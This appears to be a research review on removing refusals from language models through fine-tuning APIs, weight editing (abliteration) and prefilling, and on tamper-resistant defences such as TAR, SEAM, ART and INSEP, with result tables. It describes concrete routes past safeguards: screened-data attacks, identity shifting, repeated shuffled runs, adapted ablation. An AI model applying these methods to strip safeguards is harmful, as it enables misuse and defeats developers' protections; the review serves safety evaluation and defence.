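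On these numbers, nearly all the difference comes from the filters. But if the attacker has retrained the model, the filters might catch a larger share, because the attacker no longer needs a jailbreak and can ask plainly, which makes requests easier to recognise. They might also catch a smaller share, because the attacker can teach the model to disguise its answers.

Editing the weights matters more when a model resists jailbreaks well. When Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction in Llama-2 7B and left out its system prompt, the model complied more than twice as often as under one of the best prompt attacks. On Qwen 7B, the two methods worked about equally well. A developer that relies only on strong refusal training can therefore lose the most protection when attackers can edit the weights.

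### Fine-tuning APIs and their checks

The UK AI Security Institute's comparison includes no time for fine-tuning APIs, and the institute notes that it often doesn't have access to them. Evidence about these APIs comes mainly from academic researchers and companies.

A provider of a fine-tuning API can intervene before, during and after training. Microsoft screens the training data and stops the job if it finds content above a set severity level. It then tests the finished model for harmful answers before the customer can use it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a test covering 13 categories, including self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model. It also runs safety checks on fine-tuned models once customers are using them.

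After Qi and colleagues' 2023 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argued in a policy brief that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

By early 2025, the same kinds of attack worked much less well on OpenAI's service. When Kazdan and colleagues tried to train GPT-4o on openly harmful data, OpenAI blocked the job. Identity shifting, which had worked well on GPT-3.5 Turbo, got harmful answers from GPT-4o only 1.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% before fine-tuning. The same attack reached 73% on Llama 3 8B, which the researchers trained themselves, but they used five times as many examples.

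A fine-tuning attack should not make a model safer. The researchers suspect that OpenAI moderates fine-tuned models more strictly than ordinary ones.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found a similar contrast with harmless data. They trained two small open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the same everyday questions and answers. After training, the open models complied with more harmful requests, while GPT-4o-mini complied with fewer.

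Partway through the study, OpenAI warned the researchers that it had flagged their account for generating political campaign material. They attributed the warning to ten of their 440 test requests and left those out of the remaining tests. The incident shows that OpenAI was monitoring what its fine-tuned models produced. Fraser and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added safeguards either during training or when the model answered, but they could not see which, so they could not tell how much fine-tuning had weakened the model itself. GPT-4o-mini may also have been harder to damage than the two open models.

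### Getting past the checks

These checks worked against known attacks but not against new ones. Kazdan and colleagues devised an attack whose training data passed OpenAI's screening, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o answered 57% of harmful requests. OpenAI paid them a bounty for reporting the attack. On Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which they fine-tuned through Amazon's service, the rate rose from 1.3% to 72%. A few months later, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning could remove nearly all refusals from the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then allowed customers to fine-tune.

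Screening can limit the damage even when it fails to stop an attack. One Google service did no screening, so Murphy and colleagues could compare openly harmful data with disguised data that gets past other providers' screens. The openly harmful data made Gemini 1.5 Flash about 50 percentage points more harmful than the disguised data did. For the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, the difference was only 10 to 20 points, apparently because the disguised data already worked so well.

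*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reproduced eight published attacks on OpenAI's service, and all of them got past its existing checks. One was a version of identity shifting, so OpenAI had only partly succeeded in blocking that attack on GPT-4o. Some of the resulting models behaved normally in a standard safety test and gave harmful answers only when a prompt took a particular form, so a provider that ran only the standard test would approve them.

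The researchers then built an auditor from Claude Sonnet 4. It could read the training data, query both the original and the fine-tuned model, and design tests for anything suspicious it found. It gave each fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. With all its tools, it detected 56.2% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

That figure is uncertain because it rests on 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of harmless ones, so a 1% false-positive rate means one false alarm. When the researchers set the threshold high enough to avoid that one, the detection rate fell to 6.2%. With a smaller set of tools, the detection rate was 45.3% with no false alarms. Some of the false alarms may also have been justified, since harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals.

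If a provider runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and ten are malicious, then at the rates above the auditor would catch five or six of the ten and flag about 100 honest customers. The provider could manage this if it had staff to review each case, but four or five malicious models would still get through.

### Defences during training

A provider can also change the training itself, because it runs the software. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested four earlier defences of this kind in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful examples and measured the attack success rate after 5, 10 and 20 passes through the data. The rate was 1.5% before training.

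| Defence | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Mixing safety examples into the customer's data | 25.4% | 36.3% | 64.7% |
| Alternating between safety examples and the customer's data | 12.0% | 26.5% | 55.8% |
| Linking safety examples to a secret trigger that the provider adds to prompts | 10.0% | 15.4% | 46.3% |
| Protecting the opening tokens of answers | 4.6% | 10.8% | 26.4% |

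All four helped but weakened as training went on. Even with the most effective, which builds on the work of Qi, Panda and colleagues, the success rate rose more than fivefold between 5 and 20 passes. A provider could limit the number of passes, but honest customers sometimes need long training to get good results.

Zhang and colleagues propose a method that changes each training step. With a single safety direction, it works much like directional ablation, except that the defender applies it to changes in the weights. Let g be the change that the customer's data calls for, and let ŝ be a unit vector pointing towards safer behaviour. If g points partly away from ŝ, so that ŝ·g is negative, the provider replaces it with

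g′ = g − ŝ(ŝ·g).

The new step does not change safety along that direction, and the model can still learn from updates at right angles to it. The researchers found they could estimate the main safety direction from a single example. They report that the method preserved nearly all the original safety, even with harmful training data and long training. A more demanding test would use attackers who knew about the defence and designed their data to get around it.

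In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning, and found that a defence from one stage rarely worked against attacks from the others. A provider can respond by combining several defences.

### Have these attacks become more expensive?

The fees for fine-tuning attacks have risen since 2023, when Qi and colleagues paid less than $0.20. Kazdan and colleagues paid about $85 to attack GPT-4o, and Murphy and colleagues paid an average of $50 for each job, which took 1.5 to 4 hours. But the later attacks used far more training data, and providers charge by the amount of data, so the higher fees don't necessarily mean that safeguards had become much stronger. Fees like these would deter few serious attackers.

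The later attacks also took little work once somebody had invented them. Murphy and colleagues removed the refusals of GPT-4.1, then the newest OpenAI model open to fine-tuning, with ten minutes of engineering time and in less than an hour including training. In several cases, newer models appeared more vulnerable than older ones. Providers had blocked old attacks, which forced researchers to invent new ones, but up to mid-2025 there was little sign of weak convergence, because the easiest attack that still worked continued to take little work.

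In 2026, OpenAI began to close its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI, organisations that had never used fine-tuning could not start after 7 May. From 2 July, it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

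OpenAI does not give safety as a reason, and its supervised fine-tuning was by then limited to the GPT-4.1 family, released in April 2025. Still, new customers can no longer pay OpenAI to train away a model's refusals, whereas a developer that has released its weights cannot stop people from fine-tuning them.

### How far fine-tuning APIs separate the two causes

Changing the weights and the provider's loss of control both contribute to the difference. Fine-tuning APIs provide good evidence that changing the weights can remove most refusals even while a provider screens the data, runs the training and tests the result. Identity shifting worked on a local copy of Llama 3 8B but failed on GPT-4o, which suggests that the provider's control still matters after the weights have changed.

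Attacks through a provider's fine-tuning service don't show how much of the difference comes from changing the weights and how much from the provider losing control. A customer can change the weights only by choosing training data, so these attacks leave out abliteration and any training method the provider doesn't offer. They may understate what an attacker with full access can do. Providers also keep many of their safeguards secret, so when a fine-tuned GPT-4o refuses, an outsider can't tell whether the refusal training survived or another safeguard caused the refusal.

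The attacks described here also used older or smaller models than those with the strongest defences. Researchers got past the checks on those services in 2025, but their attacks don't show how well the classifiers that now protect the best-defended models would work on a model that no longer refuses.

A more direct experiment would compare four hosted versions of the same open-weight model, with filters on or off and refusals intact or removed. Equally skilled attackers would spend the same amount of time on each version. None of the studies described here did this, so any estimate of how much each factor contributes has to rely on comparisons between different models.

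## Are newer open-weight models harder to strip of their refusals?

The evidence so far doesn't show that refusals are getting steadily harder to strip from open-weight models. Particular edits fail on some newer models, but other edits usually work on them. If each new release took more work to strip than the last, that would be a sign of convergence, just as rising jailbreak times are when a provider keeps the weights.

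### Five pairs of releases

The developer of a recent method for removing refusals reports that ordinary abliteration usually works on older models but "tends to be woefully inadequate" on the latest ones. Young tested that claim on five pairs of models. Each pair had an older and a newer model from the same developer, released 9 to 23 months apart.

Young edited every model with at least three methods that erase a refusal direction in different ways, and with the newer, optimisation-based method. The newer method adjusts the weights, without looking for a direction, until the model processes harmful requests more like harmless ones. It is meant to leave the processing of harmless requests unchanged.

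Each method was allowed 100 trials per model. In each trial, software tried a different version of the edit, counted the refusals on 100 practice prompts, and measured how much the edit changed the beginning of the model's answers to harmless requests. Among the versions that kept this change within a set limit, Young chose the one with the fewest refusals. Young then tested the edited models on 972 harmful prompts that had not been used in the search, and used the safety classifier WildGuard to identify refusals.

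The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points. The last two columns give each model's lowest refusal rate under any of Young's methods.

| Older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based methods (average) | After optimisation-based method | Lowest rate, older | Lowest rate, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 | 3.9% | 14.0% |
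| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 | 26.6% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 | 4.7% | 18.0% |

The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, fit the developer's claim best. Before editing, both refused about 84% of the prompts. After the direction-based edits, the older model refused 21% on average and the newer one, Olmo 3.1, refused 58%. But after the optimisation-based method, Olmo 3.1 refused only 10.8%, slightly less than the older model. Olmo 3.1 is therefore more resistant to direction-based edits, but an attacker can use the optimisation-based method instead.

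The two larger Qwen models showed the reverse. The optimisation-based method cut the older model's refusal rate to 6.1% but left the newer one's at 40.4%. One of the direction-based methods cut the newer model's rate to 14.0%.

Some of the increases also reflect higher refusal rates before editing. Qwen3.8 refused 13.1 points more than its predecessor before the direction-based edits and 10.7 points more after them. The newer Mistral model refused 17.9 points more than the older one before the edits and slightly less after them, so the edits removed more refusal from the newer model.

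### How much could be chance?

The search for a good edit is partly random, and Young repeated it only for the two small Qwen models. The second search gave a different refusal rate for all ten combinations of model and method, with a median change of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. The 14.2-point increase that followed the optimisation-based method in the first search disappeared in the second.

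From these repeats, Young estimated that the result of one search has a standard deviation of σ = 9.2 points. A comparison between two models involves two searches, so its standard deviation is

σ√2 ≈ 13 points.

A difference on one method therefore has to exceed about 26 points to stand out clearly from this noise. Averaging over three methods reduces the standard deviation of the difference to σ√(2/3) ≈ 7.5 points, and OLMo's 36.9-point increase is almost five times that.

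This calculation assumes that the noise is equally large at every refusal rate. It may well be smaller when a model refuses almost everything or almost nothing, and Young also ran the analysis on that assumption. Only OLMo's direction-based increase exceeded the noise under both assumptions. Even that result depends on the estimate of σ, which comes from ten repeats on much smaller models.

### How the test prompts changed the verdict

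Of the 972 prompts, 772 came from public test sets. Young compiled the other 200, all requests for malicious code, from existing collections. After the direction-based edits, the newer Gemma model's refusal rate was 49.3 percentage points higher than the older one's on the code requests but 6.8 points lower on the public prompts. Judged on the public prompts alone, Gemma would seem to have become slightly easier to strip of its refusals.

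OLMo's increase was much larger on the public prompts (45.2 points) than on the code requests (4.8 points). Developers may have used the public prompts in safety training for their newer models, which would make those models look more resistant than they are.

The choice of WildGuard as the judge could also have affected the OLMo result. The Allen Institute developed both WildGuard and OLMo, and the training data for both OLMo models include prompts from WildGuard's data. The increase was 32.3 points with a second judge, from Qwen's developers, instead of 36.9, so the choice of judge probably doesn't explain the increase. No human checked the labels from either judge.

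The choice of attack method can be as misleading as the choice of prompts. The optimisation-based method reduced Gemma 4's refusals from 89.3% of the prompts to 0.6%, but after the simplest direction-based edit, the model still refused 90.1%. A test using only that edit would have made the model seem almost immune.

### What a patient attacker can do

Young's experiment measures something slightly different from the cost c(n). Let Rₙ(b) be the lowest refusal rate an attacker can reach on the n-th release with budget b, without doing unacceptable damage to the model. If the attacker wants a refusal rate of at most ρ, then

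c(n) = the smallest b for which Rₙ(b) ≤ ρ.

Young fixed the search budget and measured the remaining refusal rate. A higher rate suggests, but doesn't prove, that removing a model's refusals takes more effort. One model might keep most of its refusals through the first 100 trials and lose them soon afterwards, while another loses most of them quickly but keeps the rest through a much longer search.

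Refusals can be cut further than they were within Young's budget. Young tested eight stripped models that outsiders had published, and four of them refused less than Young's best version of the same model. One edited version of Qwen3.8 refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for Young's best. For Olmo 3.1, the figures were 0.7% and 10.8%. These edits changed the models' ordinary answers more than Young's did, but average scores on five tests of ability moved by no more than a point.

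Both published edits also reached lower refusal rates than Young's best results on the older models in the same pairs. Qwen3.8 and Olmo 3.1 may therefore appear harder to strip because the search was short. The comparison is uneven, because a longer search might have stripped the older models further too, and Young found no published edit of OLMo 2 32B to compare. Young therefore treats the measured refusal rates as upper bounds on the rates that would remain after a determined attack.

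The search budget was small. Searching for a direction-based edit of one of the larger models took a median of 18 minutes on a single data-centre GPU, and the optimisation-based method took 81 minutes. Even if the slower search took ten times as long, it would finish within a day, and only one person would have to run it because everyone else could download the result.

### Does size protect a model?

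In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) tested directional ablation on GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion weights, more than four times as many as the largest model Arditi and colleagues studied. In GLM-5.3-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain hundreds of small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token.

The unedited model refused 51% to 100% of the requests in each of seven sets of harmful prompts. After the edit it refused 8% to 48%, a fall of 41 to 89 percentage points depending on the set. Erasing a random direction had almost no effect, so the fall was not simply a result of disturbing the weights. Shi and colleagues detected no loss of ability on four tests, but their samples were small enough that they could have missed a drop of up to 3.7 points on one of them.

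On a separate set of 256 harmful prompts, the standard edit reduced this model's refusal rate only from 94.9% to 88.3%, while an adapted version reduced it to 17.3%. A new architecture can therefore make a model look resistant until someone adapts an old attack to it. The first attacker has to do that extra work, but those who follow have much less to do.

On one prompt set, the edited model still refused 62% of requests involving violence, 50% of those for sexual content and 48% of those involving hate or harassment. The researchers fitted twelve further edits to these subjects, and each left 20% to 47% of the refusals in place. Each category had only 22 to 26 prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the model kept refusing requests on the same subjects throughout.

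This offers limited reassurance to a developer worried about serious misuse, because on another prompt set the edited model refused none of 31 cybercrime requests and only 16% of 19 requests about chemical and biological harm.

Shi and colleagues have a commercial interest in the result. Their company has published the stripped model, and they argue that security tools need models willing to work with malicious material. Their refusal figures come from an automatic judge without human labels. They studied only one model and did not compare it with an earlier GLM release. The experiment therefore shows that the model's size and new architecture did not prevent ablation, but not whether they made ablation harder.

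A broader comparison, *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026), applied the same edit to 24 open-weight models with between 600 million and a trillion weights. It found no simple relationship between a model's size and how much its refusals fell. Refusals fell by 22.8 points in the trillion-weight Kimi K2 but not at all in Mistral Large, which is about an eighth of its size. Within the Qwen3 generation, they fell by 38.9 points in the 8B model and 1.4 points in the 14B model.

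Hadetskyi and colleagues conclude that the safety training method best predicted how much refusal a model lost, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Several methods appear in only one company's models, so their effects are hard to separate from everything else that company does. They also list the same method for both of those Qwen3 models, so it can't explain the difference between them.

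A model that resisted this edit was not necessarily secure. Hadetskyi and colleagues work for Cracken AI, which wants uncensored models for authorised hacking, and they designed the edit to remove refusals about cybersecurity while keeping others. They acknowledge that other tools can remove Mistral Large's refusals in general. Mistral Small also lost less than a point in their experiment, yet Young reduced the refusal rate of a closely related version from 73.6% to 4.0%. Scoring may explain part of this gap, since Hadetskyi and colleagues counted refusal phrases.

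### Training that leaves more refusal in place

Commercial releases differ in many ways at once, which makes comparisons between them hard to interpret. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this problem by using six versions of one small model, SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion weights. The versions differ in how their developers built safety into pre-training.

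One version was trained on unfiltered data and another only on text that classifiers had rated safe. The developers then made further versions by adding unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary text, labels marking harmful content, examples of refusals, or all three. Agnihotri and colleagues tested each version before and after erasing a refusal direction.

The version that combined everything lost very little refusal to the edit and kept the most overall. Adding only the rewritten passages to the safe data produced a model that refused more harmful requests than any other version before the edit but answered many of them afterwards. A high refusal rate before the edit is therefore a poor guide to how much refusal will remain afterwards.

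Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that the full recipe spreads safety signals more widely through the model, so erasing one direction removes less. They did not measure that spread. They also describe refusal training alone as fragile, but none of the six versions shows its effect separately, because the examples of refusals always came with filtered data and rewritten passages. In that combination, the refusal examples reduced the effect of the edit.

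The test gave each model only 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, so a single answer changed a refusal rate by two percentage points, and a rate near 50% had a margin of error of about 14 points. People labelled the answers to only ten of the prompts to check the automatic judges. The researchers also used one simple edit and did not search for a better one. A Qwen3 model lost no refusals in this test, but Hadetskyi and colleagues removed many from Qwen3 8B with a different edit.

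Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers a possible reason why training matters. Developers often train models on refusals that begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". If every example pushes the model towards the same first word, the resulting changes may concentrate in very few directions.

Labunets measures this with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which a set of vectors is spread. If f is the share of training refusals that start with the most common first token, the stable rank of the first-token targets is

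1/f.

It equals 1 if all the refusals start the same way and 16 if they are divided equally among 16 openings. The model's activations were much more concentrated than the targets, but they also spread out as the openings became more varied.

In the main test, Labunets trained copies of a one-billion-weight OLMo 2 model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between one and 16 openings. Training continued until each copy refused about 60% of the time. Erasing a single direction then removed fewer refusals from the copies with more varied openings. Labunets did not test an attacker who erases several directions and considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence.

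Young mentions this mechanism as a possible reason Olmo 3.1 resists direction-based edits, but did not measure it in that model. It would be consistent with the success of the optimisation-based method, which doesn't depend on refusal lying along one direction.

### Slow progress or no trend?

Some evidence suggests that refusals are slowly becoming harder to remove. In four of the five older-newer model pairs Young compared, the newer model refused more after direction-based edits. The standard edit also failed on GLM-5.3-Flash until researchers adapted the edit, and hobbyists who strip refusals from models report similar trouble with recent releases.

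The averages are too uncertain to confirm that newer models are harder to strip of their refusals, or to rule out a substantial difference in either direction. Across the four larger pairs, newer models kept 12.8 points more refusal after the direction-based edits, with a 95% interval from −13.9 to +39.5. After the optimisation-based method, they kept 1.3 points more on average, with differences ranging from 26.0 points less to 34.4 points more across individual pairs.

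Two releases also can't establish a trend, as attacks on Gemma models show. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran an automated search for jailbreaks that changed only the prompts. Its success rates against Gemma 1 to 4 were 21.3%, 19.0%, 33.7% and 12.3%. Safeguards would seem to be getting worse from a comparison of only Gemma 2 and 3, but improving rapidly from one of only 3 and 4. Mitra ran the search three times on each model, too few for statistical significance, but every run on Gemma 3 succeeded more often than any run on Gemma 2 or 4.

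Gemma 4 also shows why jailbreak tests can't replace tests of editing. It was the hardest of the four models to jailbreak in Mitra's experiment, but Young's optimisation-based method removed its refusals more completely than those of any other model Young tested.

The other explanation, that resistance varies with training and architecture and has no overall trend, fits these results better. It explains why models of the same generation differ so much and why one edit can work on a model that resists another. Progress is still possible under this explanation, since the SmolLM2 experiment suggests that developers could choose training that makes simple edits less effective. A good test would be to follow several releases from one developer, repeat each search, and measure how much effort it takes to reach the same low refusal rate every time.

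Even if abliteration became clearly harder, c(n) might not rise, because an attacker can use whichever method is easiest. Young left fine-tuning out of the comparison. A developer who blocked every edit described here would still face attacks such as the single-prompt training by Russinovich and colleagues.

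## Can a safeguard be built that survives changes to the weights?

Ordinary refusal training does little to stop an attacker who has the weights. Since 2024, researchers have tried to make safeguards tamper-resistant, meaning that they survive deliberate changes to a model's weights or activations. Some train the model against simulated attacks, some try to hide the refusal direction, and others keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. When outside testers have attacked defences that leave the knowledge in the model, they have broken or badly weakened most of them. Leaving the knowledge out looks more promising, but it works only for specialised knowledge, and an attacker can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

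### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known defence of this kind is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, begin by giving a model an ordinary safeguard. They then train it further, and at every step they run short fine-tuning attacks on temporary copies of the model and measure how harmful the copies have become. They adjust the original weights so that similar attacks will achieve less. If θ stands for the weights and A(θ) for the weights after attack A, the training looks for the θ that minimises

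average of H(A(θ)) + λR(θ).

H measures harm after the attack, R measures how far the unattacked model has drifted from its ordinary behaviour, and λ sets the balance between them.

Much depends on what the training rewards. When it rewarded the model for keeping the attacker's training loss high, the model learned to make the loss very high for the first few steps of an attack and low afterwards, so the attacker soon recovered. Rewarding the attacked copy for being uncertain about its next token worked better, and eventually hindered the simulated attacks from start to finish.

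They tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but not itself dangerous. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The table shows the percentage answered correctly. The last two columns are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which typically ran for 500 steps.

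| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | Best other defence, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by 10.6 percentage points on average. A version of TAR meant to protect refusals was much less effective. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded against it 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the model with ordinary refusal training.

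### Why small changes to an attack can overturn the result

When outsiders first tested TAR, its developers were claiming that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but in the current version of their paper they claim hundreds. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations on harmful requests towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a model protected this way still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

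Their software had always presented those examples in the same order. Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled the order and ran each attack five times. At two of the three training speeds they tried, the most successful run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama 2. They also repeated three attacks on TAR, including two that its developers had recorded as complete failures. The most successful run of each raised accuracy on the biosecurity questions above 60%, close to the undefended model's accuracy.

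The original results were within the range of the repeated runs, so nobody had misreported anything. But an attacker can run the same attack several times and keep the best result. If an attack works 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent runs succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

Averaging over different attacks can hide the same problem. Suppose 25 attacks leave a model guessing, with 25% accuracy, and one restores it to 70%. The average is 26.7%, which looks like a successful defence even though the last attack breaks it. Of the 28 attacks in TAR's original biosecurity tests, 20 were variations on one method using the same data. LoRA was one of the variations that worked.

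Qi, Wei and colleagues also found a likely reason why some attacks on TAR had failed. The defence made the first few training steps enormous, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. When the researchers started the attack with smaller steps, training went smoothly and reliably restored most of the lost accuracy. TAR's developers had chosen their measure of harm partly to avoid a defence that worked only in the first steps, but the model they released seems to have depended on those steps.

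Both defences also hid knowledge they were supposed to remove. Further training on biology text covering knowledge that TAR wasn't meant to remove restored much of the model's accuracy on the biosecurity questions. That text shouldn't have contained the missing knowledge, so the model must have kept it. For RepNoise, training on 100 harmless examples restored many of the harmful answers. In an early release of TAR, some of the hidden knowledge was accessible without any further training. The model scored about 25% in the standard test format but more than 45% when the researchers put the same questions in a chat format and read its full answers. A later release fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

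To claim that a safeguard is durable is to claim that it withstands every attack within some budget. Tests cover only a sample of those attacks, and one successful variation refutes the claim. Qi, Wei and colleagues recommend narrower claims, like the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

The same thing has happened to other defences. Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but that the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps when other people tested them. Part of that gap arises because one step usually processes a batch of examples, but TAR's claim of 5,000 was in steps, so the difference in units doesn't explain its shortfall. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable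 open-weight AI systems* puts the resistance of such methods lower still, at dozens of examples and a matter of minutes.

TAR's effect on ordinary abilities complicates even its successes. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, tested 11 models every 100 steps during attacks of 500 steps. At each point they multiplied a model's error rate on the biosecurity questions by its average accuracy on three general tests, so that a model could score well only if it was both safe and useful. The TAR model came last with 0.145, while an undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. (TamperBench likewise found that much of TAR's apparent resistance may come from lost ability.)

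The TAR model got about 92% of the biosecurity questions wrong during the attacks. Guessing would get about 75% wrong, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training, did best of the three defences tested. Its score of 0.321 is too close to the undefended model's to count as an improvement, because each test had only 100 questions.

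### Models that are meant to self-destruct

SEAM, introduced in *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), takes a different approach. It lets the attacker fine-tune the model but tries to make the result useless. Let g_h be the direction in which a change to the weights would most quickly raise the model's loss on harmful examples, and g_b the same direction for ordinary examples. An attacker lowers the harmful loss by moving the weights a small distance η against g_h. To a first approximation, this changes the ordinary loss by

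−η(g_h · g_b).

SEAM trains the model until the gradients of its loss on harmful and ordinary data point in roughly opposite directions. Every fine-tuning step towards harmful answers then raises the loss on ordinary data, so an attacker who keeps going should end up with a model that can't do much of anything.

According to its developers, the defence lowered average accuracy on four general tests only from 51.6% to 50.8%, and customers could still train the model for harmless tasks about as well as before.

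The trap works only if the attacker follows g_h, and an attacker using abliteration doesn't. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) therefore tests SEAM and TAR against abliteration and prefilling, neither of which involves training. In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue.

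The two methods raised success rates against SEAM and TAR from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96% in tests using three sets of harmful requests and models from three families. The table shows the rates for Llama 3.1 8B before and after abliteration.

| Set of requests | Ordinary refusal training | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
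| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

Prefilling alone was much weaker on this model, adding at most ten percentage points. It did better on smaller ones.

These figures assume an attacker who tries 96 versions of the edit, and they count a request as answered if any version worked. A single version, chosen beforehand on other requests, did less well against SEAM, succeeding 58% of the time on BeaverTails, 84% on AdvBench and 8% on HarmBench. But five versions were enough to reach 90% on HarmBench, so the extra effort was small.

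TAR held up better but did worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It scored 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model and 63.0% for SEAM. Its result on HarmBench is unclear, because Kuo and colleagues give 33% in one comparison and 77% in another, apparently for the same attack.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found the same weakness in another model with a self-destructive safeguard, using both refusal ablation and a combination of prefilling and a malicious system prompt. Both studies tested defences against attacks outside their stated purpose. Attackers aren't bound by that purpose and are likely to try the easiest methods first, so these tests are useful even though they may seem unfair to the developers.

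### Training a model to refuse after ablation

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which uses TAR's basic idea but simulates a different attack. At each step, ART abliterates a copy of the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the abliterated copy becomes worse at producing harmful answers.

On Gemma 3 1B, ART cut the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%, but the model also began to refuse 11% of harmless requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, ART cut the rate from 99% to 65%, but a fine-tuning attack succeeded about 77% of the time with or without it. Adding ART to TAR, the best combination tested, brought the success rate down to 43% for the fine-tuning attack and 67% for abliteration.

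Others have tried to change where the refusal signal appears. Extended refusals spread it over more tokens, so less depends on any one position. A method called DDO adds a strong decoy signal. An attacker who looks for the refusal direction finds and erases the decoy, leaving the real refusal mechanism in place. Another method, AMRA, moves the refusal signal to randomly chosen directions and adjusts the parts of the model that read it.

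Defences of this kind may not last. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *INSEP* that the attacker can estimate a new direction from other prompts, at another layer or from another token. Their own defence is meant to remove the information the estimate depends on.

Abliteration works because harmful and harmless requests produce different activations along the refusal direction r̂. Let m_h and m_b be the average components along r̂ for the two groups, and v_h and v_b their variances. INSEP measures how far apart the groups are by

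d = (m_h − m_b)² / (v_h + v_b).

If the averages are 4 apart and each variance is 1, then d = 8 and the groups hardly overlap. If training brings the averages to 1 apart and raises each variance to 2, then d falls to 0.25 and the groups overlap heavily. Erasing r̂ would then remove little that distinguishes them.

Reducing d alone could destroy refusal, since the model might no longer recognise harmful requests. The researchers therefore also penalise changes to the model's original refusals and to its answers to harmless requests. Refusal then has to rely on features of the activations that erasing r̂ leaves intact. At each step, the software searches for the prompts that are still easiest to tell apart and trains on those.

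Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights. The table gives some of their results for Qwen2.5 7B. Harm is scored from 0 to 1, and coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text. The overall score is the product of safety averaged over five attacks, the quality of the answers, and the share of general knowledge retained.

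| Defence | Harm after standard ablation | Harm after automated search for the best edit | Harm after prefilling | Coherence | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.29 |

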